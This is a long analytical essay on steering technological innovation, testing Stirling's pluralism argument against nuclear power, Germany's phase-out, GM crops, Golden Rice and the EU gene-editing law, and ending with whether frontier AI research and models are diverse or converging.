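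A more radical group holds that nobody should steer innovation. *Directing innovation towards just outcomes* (2024) traces this view to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no government can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. His followers conclude that only competition can discover which technologies are worth having. They also argue that a state that directs entrepreneurs wrongly forces them to serve other people's ends. As evidence, they point to disappointing results from Swedish innovation programmes, and to nineteenth-century industrialisation, which happened without large public research budgets. The article replies that governments helped create the conditions for many new technologies, and that markets give little weight to the needs of people who can't afford to buy anything.

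Stirling replies that incumbents will steer innovation if the public does not. Hayek's followers could answer that government steering would only add to the incumbents' power. But precaution requires less knowledge than choosing a winner. A government can ban a poisonous paint without knowing which paint is best, and manufacturers can still compete to replace it. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on poisonous substances are compatible with competition, as long as the benefits exceed the costs.

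### When restraint costs little

The branching argument holds when people have a workable substitute, the hazard is specific to the restrained path, somebody can enforce the restraint, and the substitute has time to mature.

Paint for ships' hulls shows what happens when one of them fails. Suppose a country's ship owners save 100 a year by using a poisonous paint that keeps barnacles off, but the poison costs the country's oyster farmers 60. The country's net gain is 40 a year. A milder paint would save the ship owners 90 and cost the oyster farmers 10, for a net gain of 80. The table shows the result of banning the poisonous paint.

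| Situation | Value to the country each year |
|---|---|
| No ban | 40 |
| Ban, with all four conditions met | 80 |
| Ban, but there is no substitute | 0 |
| Ban, but the substitute is just as poisonous | 30 |
| Ban, but it covers only a tenth of the ships in the country's waters | 35 |
| Ban, but the substitute takes five years to develop | 0 for five years, then 80 |

If there is no substitute, the ban protects the oysters, but the ship owners lose more than the oyster farmers gain. Governments in this position can often make the existing technology safer. In the early twentieth century, doctors could see a broken bone inside the body only with an X-ray, so shielding and lower doses made more sense than a ban. Sometimes substitutes exist but nobody examines them. When American refiners adopted the fuel additive MTBE, which later polluted groundwater, the alternatives included bioethanol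 and better engines, but the European Environment Agency found little sign that anyone had formally compared them.

A ban is pointless or even harmful if the substitute shares the hazard. The first replacements for CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, though less severely. The European Environment Agency suggests that regulators tolerated them too readily because they compared well with CFCs, and neglected safer alternatives. Later replacements did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Regulators can reduce this problem by restricting a dangerous property, such as the ability to destroy ozone, so that companies cannot switch to another chemical that has it. But if every development path has the same hazard, steering innovation from one to another will not remove it. The European Environment Agency accepts that society may then have to curtail or end innovation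 in a whole field.

The effect of weak enforcement depends on how far the harm and the product travel. In the table, a country that bans the paint for its own ships loses some of their fuel savings, while foreign ships keep poisoning its oysters. Governments faced this problem with tributyltin (TBT), a real hull paint ingredient that harmed shellfish. France restricted it on small boats in 1982, which helped because such boats mostly stay near home. Restricting it on large ships required a worldwide agreement, which the International Maritime Organization adopted in 2001 and brought into effect in 2008. Lobbying can undo a restriction even within one country. In 1974, after pressure from farmers, the United States temporarily lifted its ban on using DES to make farm animals grow faster, although alternatives were available.

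A substitute that works in principle may not be ready yet. If the milder paint takes five years to develop, the country needs ten years to recover what it lost by banning the old one immediately. Sweden banned antibiotics as growth promoters for farm animals in 1986. Martin Wierup, a Swedish veterinary scientist, reported in 2001 that the ban caused few problems for most animals, but that many newly weaned piglets fell ill. For about four years, farmers used more antibiotics to treat them, until better housing and management reduced the need. A government can ease the transition by announcing a ban several years ahead, but the damage continues in the meantime. The delay is reasonable if nature will recover, but much harder to justify if the damage is permanent.

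There is no trade-off between precaution and innovation when all four conditions hold and the substitute works as well as the original. If it works almost as well, the trade-off is small. In the example, the ship owners lose savings of 10, and the oyster farmers gain 50. When any condition fails, a government usually has to give up some of the technology's benefits or accept some of its harm.

Precaution may still be the right choice in those cases. If the poisonous paint cost the oyster farmers 150 a year and nothing could replace it, a ban would leave the country better off by 50, even though the ship owners would lose everything the paint saves them. The ban would be justified because the oysters are worth more than the paint, and telling the ship owners that the government was merely steering innovation would mislead them.

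Governments can also influence whether the conditions hold. A country that has already tested several hull paints can ban one quickly and cheaply, while a country that has relied on a single paint must either keep using it and harm its oysters or leave its ships unprotected. Funding alternatives early therefore makes later precaution less expensive, a further benefit of variety that the usual calculations of option value can easily miss.

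## What happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops?

No government set its policy on nuclear power or GM crops to keep several paths open. Stirling and other analysts applied that idea afterwards, although parts of it appeared at the time. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, developed several kinds of reactor side by side, all for the same purpose. Germany paid for wind and solar power while planning to close its reactors, because a government that included the Green Party wanted both. European legislators took a precautionary approach to GM crops to prevent harm, not to help other kinds of plant breeding.

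The two histories therefore can't show how well deliberate pluralism works, but they can be used to test two of the claims behind it. One is that an early advantage can put a technology in the lead even if it isn't the best. The other is Stirling's claim that holding back nuclear power or GM crops "becomes an advantage" for renewables or marker-assisted breeding.

### How light-water reactors came to dominate

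In a reactor, uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and these neutrons split more atoms. Most designs need a material called a moderator to slow the neutrons and a coolant to carry away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but they need enriched uranium, which is expensive to make. Heavy-water reactors use water with a heavier form of hydrogen and can run on natural uranium. Gas-graphite reactors use graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors.

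Few people could have predicted this in the early 1950s. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors "seemed poised to dominate" at first. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) cites a 1954 summary of American cost studies, which estimated the cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (thousandths of a dollar) for two light-water designs, 6.5 for a fast breeder reactor, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The engineer who compiled the figures warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

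Cowan attributes the success of light water largely to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, wanted submarines that could stay submerged because they didn't need air for a diesel engine. He chose light water before studies of some alternatives were complete. A submarine needs a compact reactor, but compactness matters much less for a power station. Rickover still proposed using the work for a civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, when the navy's plan for a nuclear aircraft carrier ran into trouble. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes adapting the naval design as the fastest way to get a civilian plant running. Shippingport was operating less than four years after construction began.

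By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, the main naval contractors, had finished or started eight power reactors in America and Europe. They then offered to build power stations at a fixed price and bear any unexpected costs. In 1963, General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek plant at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the Atomic Energy Commission's estimate from the previous year.

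American orders persuaded Europeans that light-water reactors had achieved a breakthrough. When Europeans began to give up their own gas-graphite designs, American utilities took this as further evidence that light water was good. The US government also subsidised reactors in Europe, but only types that Americans had tested. The reactors being ordered were much larger than those with an operating record. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

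This fits Arthur's account of how early adoption and shared expectations can decide which technology wins, except that the decisive event was neither small nor random. It is also consistent with Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubted lock-in only in private markets. The Atomic Energy Commission's research programme had included sodium-cooled, homogeneous and fast breeder reactors as well as light water. Funding several designs in the laboratory did not keep them competitive, because only one had a large customer.

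Cowan's other claim, that light water was inferior, is harder to establish. Cowan compared the share of maximum output that different reactors had achieved by 1987, and heavy water did best. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in regulation, and light water looks much better if each country is given equal weight, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their reactors so well. The measure also favors heavy-water reactors because operators can refuel them without shutting them down, and it leaves out construction costs.

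Canada and Britain tried alternatives to light water. Canada, which had uranium but no enrichment plants, developed a heavy-water design that it still uses. Britain stayed with gas cooling, but its advanced gas-cooled reactors were very late. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. Cowan reports that these reactors were more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s, yet Britain chose light water for its next station. The different national choices suggest that light water did not win on merit alone. But nobody can know how cheap heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors would have become with as many orders as light water received.

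An estimate that Cowan cites suggests that a government might have tested a rival reactor design by building two plants. The economist Martin Zimmerman calculated that completing a first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that completing a second reduced it by another 4 percent. If a rival design had followed the same pattern, two plants would have cut the cost of later ones by about 16 percent and shown how the design performed. Building two full-sized reactors is expensive, but much less so than changing course after utilities have ordered dozens.

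### Did Germany's nuclear phase-out help renewables?

Germans began protesting against nuclear plants in the 1970s, and fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster increased the opposition. According to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of all existing ones by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 people joined protests across Germany. Within months the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and returned to the 2022 deadline. The last three closed in April 2023.

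Germany began supporting renewables well before it closed many reactors. A 1991 law required electricity companies to buy renewable power, and a 2000 law guaranteed producers a fixed price for 20 years. Renewables supplied about 6 percent of Germany's electricity in 2000, 17 percent in 2010 and more than half in 2023. Jarvis and colleagues report that renewable capacity grew from 52.1 gigawatts in 2010 to 112.5 in 2017.

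German solar investment followed the subsidy rather than the nuclear closures, so it supports Stirling's prediction less than it first appears to. Germany installed about 7 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010, before Fukushima, and only slightly more in each of the next two years. In 2014, after the government had sharply reduced the guaranteed price, it installed less than 2. If the closures had been driving investment, investment should have jumped after 2011 and stayed high. It didn't, because a solar farm with a guaranteed price earns the same amount per kilowatt-hour whether or not a nuclear plant is running nearby.

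The phase-out may have helped renewables indirectly. The campaign against nuclear power gave renewables organised supporters, and the coalition that negotiated the phase-out also passed the law of 2000. German utilities, which had little enthusiasm for renewables, claimed in a 1993 newspaper advertisement that sun, water and wind could not meet more than 4 percent of the country's electricity needs, even in the long term. Without the anti-nuclear movement, politicians might have believed them. This version of Stirling's claim is plausible, but the help would have come from a political movement and its subsidies, and the closures themselves may have added little.

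Britain is a rough comparison. Its government promoted new reactors throughout the 2010s, while renewables rose from about 7 percent of electricity generation in 2010 to 43 percent in 2020. Renewables could evidently grow quickly without restraint on nuclear power, although none of Britain's new reactors had opened by 2020, so renewables faced little competition from them.

Sovacool, Stirling and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *Differences in carbon emissions reduction between countries pursuing renewable electricity versus nuclear power* (2020), which compared 123 countries over 25 years. Countries with more nuclear power tended to have less renewable power, and the researchers suggested that each crowds out the other. They also reported that renewables were associated with lower carbon emissions but nuclear power was not. Fell and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the evidence in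 *Nuclear power and renewable energy are both associated with national decarbonization* and found similar benefits from both. Countries with more nuclear power may also have less renewable power simply because a country that already gets most of its electricity from reactors has less need to build wind farms.

### What the phase-out cost

To find out what replaced the lost nuclear power, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants. It predicted each plant's output from such things as demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the transmission network. They then compared Germany as it was with a Germany that had kept its reactors. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives figures for an average year that match the 2020 working paper:

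| Terawatt-hours a year | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Coal made up for almost two-thirds of the loss. Renewables are the same in both columns, so this comparison cannot show whether the phase-out encouraged them. Deschenes (2022), summarising the final results in *Out of phase*, writes that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables, and that the effect lasted until at least 2019.

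In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. More than half of this comes from deaths caused by air pollution, mostly from coal. A widely quoted figure of about 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from the working paper, which put the total cost at $12 billion. The published total is much lower, so the working paper's death figure should not be combined with it.

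The phase-out also had benefits, chiefly a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk of an accident to think these benefits exceeded the costs. As a rough calculation, suppose the phase-out cost €5 billion a year and an accident would cost €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Avoiding accidents would then justify closing the ten reactors that Germany shut by 2017 only if they had a combined 1 percent chance of such an accident each year, or one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000.

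Nobody knows the true probability of a nuclear accident, and Stirling could object that past accidents are a poor guide to surprises. But the probability would have to be about ten times the historical rate to change the result of this calculation. People may also object to nuclear power for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as leaving waste to later generations. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that this support may partly reflect poor information, because people fear nuclear accidents but are less likely to notice illness caused by a distant coal plant.

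Some published estimates are much larger. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a campaign group that favours nuclear power, attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide to the policy by March 2026. The carbon figure needs particular care because the European Union caps the total emissions of its power stations and large factories, so extra emissions from German coal plants could force reductions elsewhere. Those reductions would not protect people living near the German plants from the extra air pollution.

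The costs came mainly from the order in which Germany closed its power stations. If the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar farms would have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. *Nuclear phase-out*, a review of the evidence, cites a warning by Renn and Marshall that closing reactors before enough renewable power is available may raise emissions. The phase-out also removed an option that would have been useful in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. At the time, according to Deschenes, Germany got 55 percent of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia.

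Critics of the phase-out were therefore more accurate about its first decade, while Stirling was more accurate than the German utilities about how far renewables could grow. The anti-nuclear movement's contribution to that growth remains uncertain, because nobody can observe a Germany with the same subsidies but without the movement.

### Mapping a disagreement about oilseed rape

GM crops reached European farms and shops in the late 1990s, and people in Britain were soon arguing about whether to grow them. In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) used multicriteria mapping to examine the dispute. They interviewed 12 prominent participants from industry, farming, universities, government advisory committees, and religious and public-interest groups.

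The study concerned oilseed rape that genetic engineers had made tolerant to a herbicide, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. All the participants appraised six ways of producing the crop:

- organic farming
- integrated pest management, which relies less on chemicals
- conventional intensive farming
- GM rape, kept separate from other rape and labelled
- GM rape, with monitoring after its release
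- GM rape, with voluntary limits on where farmers grew it

The participants' criteria covered the environment, farming, health, economics, society and ethics. An official risk assessment at the time focused on direct harm to health and the environment, and did not cover whether organic farming might meet the same need.

Participants from industry tended to rate the GM options highly, while those from environmental and consumer groups tended to put them last and organic farming first. More data on the toxicity of GM rape would have settled only part of this disagreement, because the participants were judging different things. *Finding a precautionary approach to technological developments* (2002) compared the exercise with Europe's system for assessing GM crops and criticised that system as too narrow.

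Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a group critical of genetic engineering, so she was not neutral, although the participants gave the scores themselves. Like any mapping exercise, the study compared judgements and could not show which farming system would actually do best.

Between 1999 and 2003, British researchers tested part of that question in the government's Farm Scale Evaluations, planting half of each field with a GM herbicide-tolerant crop and half with a conventional one. The GM halves had fewer weeds and weed seeds in beet and spring rape, which meant less food for farmland insects and birds, but more in maize. The maize result was partly due to atrazine, a powerful weedkiller used on many of the conventional plots, which the European Union decided to withdraw in 2003. A later analysis found that the advantage of GM maize would shrink without atrazine but would probably not disappear.

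The trials compared GM crops only with conventional farming, so they provided no evidence about organic methods. Mayer and Stirling (2004) argued in *GM crops* that experts should not be the only ones to choose the questions and comparisons. The atrazine problem supports their argument, since a different choice of weedkiller would have changed the result. The trials also supported the critics' concern that a crop could be safe to eat and still affect wildlife through the way farmers managed it.

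### Did European restrictions help marker-assisted breeding?

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004. Many governments remained opposed, and farmers in Europe have grown hardly any GM crops except an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. If Stirling is right, marker-assisted breeding, which uses genetic markers to select the offspring of ordinary crosses, should have benefited from this.

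The restrictions reduced research on GM crops. In a 2003 survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 61 percent of private-sector respondents said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Some of the money may have gone to marker-assisted breeding in Europe, but BASF's move shows that some of it could leave Europe, which is when the branching argument is weakest.

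Marker-assisted breeding also flourished where GM crops were legal. Large American seed companies used it extensively for maize while selling GM varieties. The two methods often work together, because after inserting a gene into one plant, a company uses markers to help breed that gene into its best varieties. A ban on GM crops removes that use of markers but also reduces competition from GM seed, so the restrictions could have either helped or hurt marker-assisted breeding overall.

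Stirling's example of flood-tolerant "scuba rice" shows that an alternative to genetic engineering can be very good. In *Flood-tolerant rice reduces yield variability* (2013), Dar, de Janvry and colleagues report a randomised trial in the Indian state of Odisha. They estimated that the new rice yielded 45 percent more than the popular variety after ten days under water, with no loss of yield when there was no flood. But European restrictions do not explain its success. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines developed it with partners elsewhere, while also working on GM rice.

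A fair test would compare spending on marker-assisted breeding in Europe and North America before and after 1998, for crops with GM varieties available in only one region. It would also need to account for differences in farm size, patents and public research. Without such evidence, Stirling's claim about marker-assisted breeding remains a reasonable hypothesis, but it has less support than his claim about renewables, where at least the timing and the amounts are known.

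It is also unclear how much Europe lost by growing so few GM crops. Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) and found that GM varieties had raised yields by 22 percent on average and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often have fewer other ways to control pests. The US National Academies, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no sign in national data that American yields of maize, cotton or soya had risen faster because of genetic engineering. Both findings can be true because a variety can help farmers with serious pest problems without much changing a national trend that also depends on ordinary breeding, fertiliser and weather. European farmers, with good seed and plenty of pesticides, probably lost less than Indian cotton growers would have lost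 without GM cotton.

### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Critics of precaution most often cite Golden Rice, a GM variety designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000, a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The Philippines did not permit farmers to grow Golden Rice until 2021. In April 2024, a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the crop's effects on health and the environment.

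*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, by Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), estimated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India alone. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that farmers could have planted the rice from about 2002. The original rice contained little beta-carotene. In 2005, scientists at the company Syngenta reported a version with up to 23 times as much, and breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that Asian farmers wanted. In 2014, the International Rice Research Institute acknowledged that its Golden Rice was yielding less than the local varieties it was meant to replace.

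Stone and Glover therefore argued in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that breeding problems had delayed the rice more than activists had. Activists did destroy a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and strict rules made every new version slower and more expensive to test, so opposition and regulation probably caused some of the delay. If the rice could have been ready for only the last three years of the decade Wesseler and Zilberman studied, and the losses were spread evenly over those ten years, the delay would still have led to the loss of about 420,000 years of life.

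The estimate also depends on how many people would have eaten the rice and what else governments would have done. Vitamin capsules, fortified foods and more varied diets can prevent vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, the proportion of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice, though it later rose. Breeders have also produced orange sweet potatoes rich in beta-carotene without genetic engineering, and African farmers grow them widely.

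Stirling's argument holds up better here than the most dramatic estimates suggest, because there were other ways to provide vitamin A and some worked well. But they did not reach every child, and governments could have supported them without blocking Golden Rice. A ministry can distribute vitamin A capsules in a city and still let farmers in remote villages plant the rice. Critics of precaution were right that the victims of delay are easy to overlook.

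### The European Union's new law on gene editing

Gene editing has since made the boundary between breeding and genetic engineering harder to draw. It can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In 2018, the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were subject to the existing law on genetically modified organisms, which made them very expensive to bring to market.

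The European Union has now relaxed its rules for plants made with certain new genomic techniques. The European Parliament approved the new regulation on 17 June 2026 (*Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Brunton reports that it entered into force on 16 July and that officials have two years to prepare the detailed rules, so most of it will apply from July 2028 (*EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, 2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the main change as regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them.

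The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding (Lithuanian Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). The law will treat these much like ordinary crops. Plants with more complex changes belong to category 2. They will still need authorisation, labelling and records that let officials trace them (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). National governments may ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*).

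Pluralists have particular reason to watch the patent rules, because easier approval could leave farmers with less choice of supplier if a few companies end up owning the most useful edits. Companies will be able to patent gene-edited plants, but not traits or genetic sequences that occur in nature, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). Farmers will keep the right to save and replant seed. Developers of category 1 plants must list the relevant patents in a public database, and the European Commission has a year to publish a study of how patents affect innovation, competition and seed supply.

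The new law also makes it possible to test the branching argument. If strict rules had been protecting conventional and marker-assisted breeding, companies should move money from them to gene editing as the rules relax. If the methods mainly complement each other, spending on both should rise. England relaxed its rules for similar plants in November 2025, so researchers can compare it with countries that will change theirs in 2028. They would need to record spending now, before the 2028 change, for a reliable baseline.

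### What the two cases had in common

Governments had decades to decide what to do about both technologies. Nearly fifty years passed between the first large German protests against nuclear power and the closure of the country's last reactor, and Germany reversed its policy twice in that time. The European Union adopted its first law on releasing GM organisms in 1990 and its law on gene editing 36 years later. Britain spent several years testing GM crops and could still decide whether to grow them when the results arrived.

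Officials could also see what they were regulating. A reactor takes years to build and cannot move, and a government can close it with a single order. GM crops grow in fields that inspectors can visit, and a DNA test can usually identify them. Seeds were harder to control than reactors because they are easy to carry and copy. Brazilian farmers planted GM soya smuggled from Argentina for years before their government legalised it. Gene editing will make enforcement harder, because a test may not be able to distinguish an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation.

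In both cases, people had working substitutes. Germany could burn more coal and export less electricity as soon as the first eight reactors closed, and European farmers could keep planting conventional seed. These substitutes prevented shortages, but German coal plants polluted the air, and European farmers who could not grow GM soya still fed their animals large quantities of it from the Americas.

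## Does frontier AI follow one path or several?

Westinghouse and General Electric competed to sell nuclear power stations, but both sold light-water reactors, so their customers could choose between companies but had little choice of technology. The same may be true of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies compete fiercely, and a programmer can switch from one company's model to another's in minutes, but the presence of many developers is little evidence that they are taking AI in different directions.

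### Many developers, similar models

AI systems can differ in how people build them, what they run on, what they are for and who owns them.

| | What varies | What most frontier models share |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the model looks back at earlier text, and how much of the network is active at once | A neural network that produces text one piece at a time |
| Training | The data and the details of the method | Learning to predict huge amounts of text, then reinforcement learning (practice with rewards) |
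| Hardware | The maker of the chips, such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei | Chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly |
| Goals | Prices, safeguards and intended customers | A single model that can do as many tasks as possible |
| Ownership | Listed companies, start-ups and a few public projects | Private companies in the United States or China |

A change in one row does not have to affect the others. For example, Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities released in 2025, has unusual owners but a fairly conventional architecture.

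Models vary a good deal within the shared design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families and found growing variety in attention, the mechanism that lets a model consult earlier text. Some models now combine attention with "state space" layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a full record. But the survey covers only models that produce text one piece at a time, so it can't show how common other designs are.

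Training methods have changed quickly, though researchers tend to change them together. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked papers popular with AI researchers. In mid-2024, about a quarter of those on reinforcement learning mentioned training models on human ratings. By early 2025, about 65 percent mentioned GRPO, a newer method that compares several of a model's answers with one another. The field was evidently not locked into the old method, but a switch from one popular method to another doesn't show that several were in use at once.

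Adding another similar developer barely raises Stirling's diversity index. If ten developers receive equal shares of the money and each pair of their models differs by 0.1, on a scale where 1 means completely different, the index is 0.045. An eleventh similar developer with an equal share would raise it only to 0.0455. If a tenth of the money went instead to a project that differed from each of the original ten by 0.9, the index would rise to 0.117.

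One way to estimate how much models differ is to compare their mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them.

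The researchers then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result suggests that using different models protects people less from a shared error than one might expect.

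Similar mistakes don't prove that models share a weakness, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard, and that estimates of excess agreement depend on the models and questions compared. People would also be drawn to a tempting wrong answer. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. A better test would compare the models with equally accurate people who had worked independently.

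### Has AI research narrowed?

The best-known study of the diversity of AI research uses data from before the release of ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) identified roughly 100,000 AI articles among the 1.84 million that scientists had posted on a public website by August 2020. They used software to sort the words in the articles' summaries into topics, then measured how evenly the research was spread over the topics and how different the topics were, using Stirling's index among other measures.

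By most of these measures, the diversity of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, even though the number of AI papers was still growing fast. Only some of the measures showed a decline, so the word "narrowing" overstates the overall finding.

Klinger and colleagues also found that, in equal-sized samples of papers, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and on uses such as advertising and recommendations. They did less work on health and the ethics of AI. The difference was less clear when the study compared individual organisations. After allowing for how much each one published, only five of the 18 estimates showed a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. Stanford and MIT were among the organisations with the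 narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, so corporate ownership can't be the whole explanation.

Later studies give a mixed picture:

- *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, became more like those at a conference devoted to deep learning. Other machine-learning papers drifted further away. The most prestigious research may therefore have narrowed while the wider field remained varied.
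- Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five big conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 percent of that year's total. Research was concentrating on fewer large themes, though new topics were appearing within them.
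- Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that computer science papers grew steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Physics and mathematics papers did not.
- Du and colleagues conclude that AI research is "broadening, not converging". New topics kept appearing between 2023 and 2026, and a standard measure of how evenly papers were spread over topics stayed roughly constant.

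The last two findings are weaker than they look. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical papers came from standard wording about licences and authors' roles. The share of computer science papers following a common seven-section template rose from 1 to 19 percent, which could account for some of their growing similarity. The study also covers all of computer science, not just AI.

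Du and colleagues looked only at the 2 to 3 percent of papers that an online community had selected as notable. Their measure also treats all topics as equally different from one another, so "Multimodal LLMs" and "vision-language models" count as two topics, although both are language models that can process images. Five broad topics covered 56 percent of the papers, and three of the five were kinds of language model.

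None of these studies measures how people divide money and computing power among the approaches, which is the balance that matters most to a pluralist. A paper about an experiment on one university computer counts as much as a paper about a training run that cost a hundred million dollars, and companies publish little about their most advanced models. Suppose 20 percent of papers, but only 1 percent of spending, went to alternatives completely different from the leading approach. Stirling's index would be 0.16 for the papers and 0.01 for the spending. The research literature could therefore look diverse even if almost nobody was building the alternatives at full scale.

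### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes one way a field can narrow without anyone deciding that it should. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. But training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time did this slowly because they handled instructions one after another. LISP and Prolog, the popular programming languages in AI, also suited a rival approach in which programmers wrote rules for a computer to follow. Neural networks remained a minority interest for decades.

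This changed by accident. Companies had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

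Deep learning's success then gave chipmakers a reason to design hardware specially for it. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for methods they expect to last. This makes it increasingly expensive for researchers to try something else, an example of Arthur's increasing returns. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better recognise objects seen from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips.

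Hooker concedes that nobody can observe how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks might have disappointed anyway. Some ideas have also succeeded despite unsuitable hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for the transformer, today's usual architecture, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage at once. Yet in 2025 the start-up Inception Labs introduced a commercial text-diffusion model that runs on Nvidia's GPUs.

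State space models succeeded in a similar way. Their designers found how to express much of the computation as matrix multiplications, which existing chips do well, and several companies soon used the designs in language models. Researchers can therefore get an unusual idea adopted by adapting it to the hardware. But this favours ideas that already resemble the leading approach, so the hardware may allow many variations while excluding the most different alternatives.

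### What else could people build?

Critics of AI's current direction have proposed several alternatives. These would change different things, and some could use the same models and chips as today's AI.

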